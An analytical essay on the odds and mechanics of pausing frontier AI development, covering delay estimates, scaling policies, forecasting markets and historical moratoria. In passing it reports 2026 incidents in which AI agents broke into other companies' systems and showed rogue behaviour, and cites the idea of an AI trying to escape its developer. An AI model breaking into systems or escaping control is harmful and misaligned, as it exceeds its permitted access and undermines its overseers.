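### Why six weeks gains only days

Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both judgements can be right, because Anthropic's next model may well arrive six weeks late, which matters to customers and investors, while the company's research hardly slows.

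Researchers can keep testing new methods on small models and training existing ones. The chips set aside for the big run can do other work in the meantime. When researchers start the run in January, they will use what they have learned since November, so the model should be better than the one they would have trained earlier. The main loss is whatever help the new model would have given to research during those six weeks.

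Suppose it would have made researchers 6% faster. Over 42 days they lose 6% of 42, or about two and a half days of work. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for the same period, it would have lost the whole 42 days. (The 6% is an invented figure, and the AI Futures Project's model is more elaborate.)

A waiting period delays research more because it applies to every new model and later models should contribute more to research. If a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 14 days to use it pushes later work back by seven days. Lifland's group estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

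Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The group's estimates for that are about two months and three and a half to five months. The group assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody has measured well. But the ranking of the rules is more reliable than the exact numbers, because a rule saves more time the more research it holds up. This is also why Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

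### Promises to stop

Developers had promised conditional pauses long before the summer of 2026. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI safety levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and attached safeguards to each. Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place, it would pause training until it caught up. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe.

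Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies that October in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that a company is more likely to agree to stop if a future danger arises than to stop today, and that a clear condition for resuming makes the request easier to accept. Governments could later turn the commitments into law.

Many pause advocates thought the policies did more to justify continued development than to limit it. Siméon Campos of the French group SaferAI objected, in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), that the danger levels were too vague and that the companies had never said how much risk they considered acceptable. The policies also created a conflict of interest, because the company that stood to lose money from a pause would write the test, run it, and decide whether its own model had passed, and it could also rewrite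 the policy.

Anthropic did rewrite it, in February 2026. Under this third version, the company will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while others went ahead would help nobody. He may be right, but the condition removes most of the promise. By Amodei's own account, the leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the duty to wait would either expire quickly or never apply.

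OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has no such condition about a lead. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The first serious test was Astra, which OpenAI concluded on 7 August might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI tightened its security rules and kept many Astra jobs paused until they met the new standard. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates as Critical. OpenAI may have kept its promise, which was only to stop until safeguards were ready, but it decided for itself when they were. This suggests that a conditional pause will usually be short if the developer sets the condition for ending it.

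OpenAI has since proposed a collective version. On 30 November, according to The Next Web, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

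The labs would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Developers already track perplexity closely, and it tends to improve smoothly as they spend more on pretraining, which makes it attractive for setting limits in advance.

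Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at using tools or writing software without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their reinforcement learning as a source of the summer's rogue behaviour. A badly chosen limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that had just gone wrong. The two companies now agree that some limit is desirable, but not on how to tell when a model has reached it.

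### Would a larger warning shot force a stop?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", meaning an incident that shows a danger clearly without causing catastrophe. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI hope that such a triggering event will give a prepared movement its chance. The damage in July was small, but it was enough to halt some training at two leading companies. An incident that killed people or shut down a power grid would put far more pressure on politicians, and it would give voters who already tell pollsters they want restraint a reason to act on that view.

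Governments have reacted drastically to a disaster before. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan had shut down all its reactors by May 2012, although they had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Germany closed eight reactors at once and set a date for closing the rest. China, however, froze approvals for new plants for about a year and a half and then went back to building them. Countries responded differently to the same accident, whereas a frontier-wide AI pause would need the United States and China to react alike. Nuclear power was also easier to give up than frontier AI would be, because countries could burn gas or coal instead and did not expect a rival with more reactors to dominate them.

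Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that a developer would stop using an AI even after catching it trying to escape. He expected others at the company to call the episode a fluke or a product of odd training data, and to point out that rivals were still moving ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic responded slightly better than that in 2026, taking their incidents seriously and bringing in outside investigators. But both treated the behaviour as a defect they could repair, and resumed training within weeks.

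Blame for an incident may also fall on one company while its competitors continue. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her down. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company never recovered. Its competitor Waymo kept operating and has since expanded across the country. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also targets a single company. A court could make OpenAI pay a large sum, perhaps enough to put it out of business, and leave every other developer free to continue.

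More worryingly, a warning shot could speed up the race, because an AI that can do great damage is also a powerful weapon. When Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, the Trump administration took on a new role as gatekeeper of AI, according to Axios. It did not conclude that the country should stop building such models. In the encryption case, the NSA wants the first look at discoveries that would also help it break foreign codes. If the next incident were a Chinese cyberattack, many in Washington would take it as proof that America needed stronger AI sooner.

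A stop would also be expensive just when a government was trying to prevent panic. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record third of the country's wealth is in shares.

A crisis is most likely to bring a frontier-wide pause if no single company is to blame, engineers have no quick fix, and the US and Chinese governments both feel threatened. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 met these conditions about as well as any event has. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They kept testing underground, and their combined arsenals more than doubled by the mid-1980s.

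They managed even that much partly because their diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and had drafts to return to. Governments that wanted to stop AI development after a disaster would have much less to work with. MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty, but no government has adopted it as a negotiating text, and the verification tools the employees asked for in July do not yet exist.

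## What odds have forecasters given, and how good are they?

Forecasters began estimating the odds of a pause within two months of the 2023 letter. The forecasting website Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop that spring for about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports median forecasts of a 15% chance that compute restrictions would be in force by 2027, and a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring each to be open about its large training runs. Only five or six people answered a typical question, so one person changing their answer could move the median by several points.

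With less than a month to go, the United States has no limit on training compute. On other questions the participants were too pessimistic. They put the chance of compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 at 15%, but President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, for runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The participants also gave even odds that, before 2027, three of the largest labs would jointly commit to limiting the development or deployment of capabilities. Arguably this happened in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold. Each company would set its own threshold, so the promise constrained them very little.

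The workshop also produced a rare estimate of how much a crisis would raise the odds. Participants put the chance of American compute restrictions by 2025 at 10% without a prior "moderate AI catastrophe" and 30% with one. They defined such a catastrophe loosely, as a disaster that led a senior minister or head of state in one of five major powers to express concern publicly. So they thought restrictions unlikely even after an incident. The aftermath of the 2026 break-ins fits that view, because Washington responded with a voluntary accord and put no limit on training.

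### Odds on a single company

In March 2024, Metaculus opened *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), a question about company pauses before 2026. By 2025, 85 people had made forecasts, and the community estimate was 2.5%. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a copy of the question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Its price was 12% when it had 57 traders and 4% when it had 59.

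None of the three companies announced such a pause before the deadline. This slightly favours the low estimates. A forecaster who said 2.5% gave this outcome a 97.5% chance, and one who said 12% gave it an 88% chance, so it was only about 1.1 times as likely on the first view as on the second. Showing who was better calibrated would take many such questions.

On 10 October 2026, the betting site Polymarket posted that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) repeated the figure as a warning to investors in chips and data centres, and said the scenario was "considered fringe just months ago". Neither the post nor the article gave the contract's rules or the amount of money behind the price. Without them, readers can't tell whether bettors seriously expected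 Anthropic to stop all its training or were making a much safer bet that it would hold back one training run. Anthropic's next announced training delay came on 30 November, a month after the bet's deadline.

### How the wording decides the answer

Anthropic's six-week delay might not have met the criteria of the Metaculus question, even if the question had still been open. According to the criteria that Manifold reproduces, one of three companies had to announce that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons, for any length of time. Anthropic is one of the three and cited security and alignment, but it delayed one model and did not name a size above which it would stop all training.

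One could still argue for "yes". If Anthropic had planned one run of 5 × 10^26 operations and nothing else above 10^26 (both figures are invented), delaying that run would in practice have stopped all of its runs above 10^26. But a strict judge would answer "no", because the question was about what a company announced, and Anthropic announced a delay to one model.

OpenAI came closer in August, when it put its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" on hold, as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The hold applied to runs based on their size, but it covered only one stage of training.

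Both cases would easily count under the rules in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*. Kalshi, a real-money exchange, offered a contract that pays if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on "any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market* records that, by February 2026, people had traded $27,258 on the version that runs to the end of the year. One user complained that companies "routinely pause development" over safety concerns, which would make the contract almost certain to pay. Manifold had a similarly loose question, under which halting the training of a specific model or delaying a product would count. Its price was 25%, but only three people had traded on it.

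The same event can therefore resolve one question as "yes" and another as "no", and neither answer would show whether the whole frontier had paused.

### Odds on a treaty or moratorium

A few open questions come closer to a frontier-wide pause. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* covers a treaty between the United States and China, and Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* covers an enforced halt. None is well traded.

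| Website | Event | Odds | People forecasting | Date of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | 22 | 2025 |
| Metaculus | The US and China sign such a treaty | 26% by 2030, 40% by 2035 | 26 | 2025 |
| Manifold | An international moratorium on frontier AGI development | 23% by the end of 2033 | 9 | March 2026 |

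The moratorium should be by far the least likely of the three. A treaty that only monitored training would count on Metaculus, but Manifold requires a binding halt or cap with real enforcement. Either the United States, China, the European Union and Britain must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must commit to imposing it on everyone else. Yet its price is close to the odds that Metaculus forecasters give for being party to any treaty at all by 2035. The nine traders may have overpriced it.

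Traders have little incentive to correct these prices. A trader who was sure that no moratorium would come could buy "no" at 77 and collect 100 in January 2034, a return of about 3.4% a year. Most traders can find a better use for their money, even play money. Prices on unlikely events many years away therefore tend to stay too high, so a price of 23% is weak evidence that anyone expects a moratorium.

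### From a yearly chance to a forecast

The chance of a pause before AGI also depends on how long AGI takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier-wide pause has a 5% chance of starting in any given year. The chance that one starts within n years is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is 14% if AGI is three years away and 40% if it is ten. Two people with the same views on the politics of a pause could therefore give very different forecasts if they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

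The 5% yearly chance is an assumption, and the record so far is too short to test it well. No frontier-wide pause has happened in the 3.7 years since the 2023 letter. If the yearly chance had been 5%, the probability of no pause in that time would have been 83%. At 20% a year, it would still have been 44%.

A constant rate was a reasonable simplification in 2023, but it is harder to defend after 2026. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, and the leading developers have asked for ways to slow down together. Both should raise the rate. More efficient training will lower it by making violations easier to hide. The rate could also jump when a government changes. If it is 2% a year for the roughly two years left in Trump's term and 10% a year afterwards, the chance of a pause within three years is still 14%, but the chance within ten years rises from 40% to 59%.

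If AI speeds up AI research but not diplomacy, AGI may arrive before diplomats can finish a treaty. Slower progress would leave more years in which a pause could happen.

### Past moratoria

Another way to estimate the odds is to look at what people did about earlier technologies. Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers, made the best-known case for optimism in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She pointed out that people fairly often hold back valuable technologies, which many people worried about AI assumed was impossible. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for about three decades, although the bacterium kills roughly half a million people a year. Countries have largely avoided cloning humans and genetically modifying babies, without a treaty and despite the possible competitive advantage. China imprisoned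 one of its scientists, He Jiankui, after he edited the genes of embryos that became children.

Grace was looking for cases of restraint, so her examples show that it is possible but not how often it happens. A base rate would also include the failures. In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, and governments did not impose one. Thousands of AI researchers signed a 2015 letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, but armies have continued to develop them. Nobody has a complete list of such requests, so any percentage would depend heavily on which ones a forecaster counted.

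We can learn more about successful requests from two pauses in biology. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or spread genes from tumour viruses. Berg later wrote that researchers universally observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments.

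The American government imposed the other pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. This halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a new system for reviewing such work.

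Both pauses were narrow. Other biology research continued, and the paused research resumed once there were rules for it. The 2014 pause did not bind laboratories abroad, or even private ones at home. These cases make the halt to AI cryptography research look fairly normal, but they are little help in estimating the odds of stopping the main business of several of the world's most valuable companies.

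Money is the more serious difference. In 1974 most genetic engineers were academics living on public grants, and Genentech, which began to commercialise their methods, was not founded until 1976. The academics who paused gave up a few months of publications, whereas a frontier AI developer would give up revenue, and perhaps its place in the market, while its investors waited for a return. Grace could reply that a streptococcus vaccine would also have been worth a great deal, but most of that value would have gone to patients, who had no powerful company lobbying for them.

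The objection that AI is easier to hide than biology is weaker. Biology is easy to hide too, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for nearly two decades after signing the 1972 convention against such weapons. A frontier training run is probably harder to hide than a laboratory growing a virus because it needs far more equipment and electricity, at least until training becomes much more efficient.

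### How expectations have moved

Between 2023 and late 2026, people came to expect far more restraint from individual companies. Aldred reports that in 2023, participants in the Metaculus workshop gave about a 25% chance that Sam Altman would publicly oppose racing by 2025. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but only in September 2026. The 2.5% on Metaculus and the 40% on Polymarket are not directly comparable because the questions differ, but it is hard to imagine traders in 2024 giving 40% to any kind of Anthropic training pause within three weeks. Axios notes that Anthropic had previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety guardrails.

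There is no comparable evidence that the odds of a treaty have shifted. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 16% chance of a US–China transparency treaty by 2030. Two years later, Metaculus forecasters gave the same chance that both countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Both estimates predate the incidents and summits of 2026, and there has been no well-traded forecast since.

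In January 2026 Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but by December, International Business Times reports, he considered a "global slowdown" more realistic than a global pause. He expects strong regulation to slow the democracies, while chip controls, better security at the labs and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) would slow China. He also expects Beijing to hold back its industry a little, because AI threatens the Communist Party's political control. The two sides would negotiate only modest restraints, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. Amodei has an interest in this outcome, since it would let Anthropic keep building. But his forecast is at least coherent, because very little of the slowdown he describes needs China's agreement, whereas a frontier-wide pause would require it.
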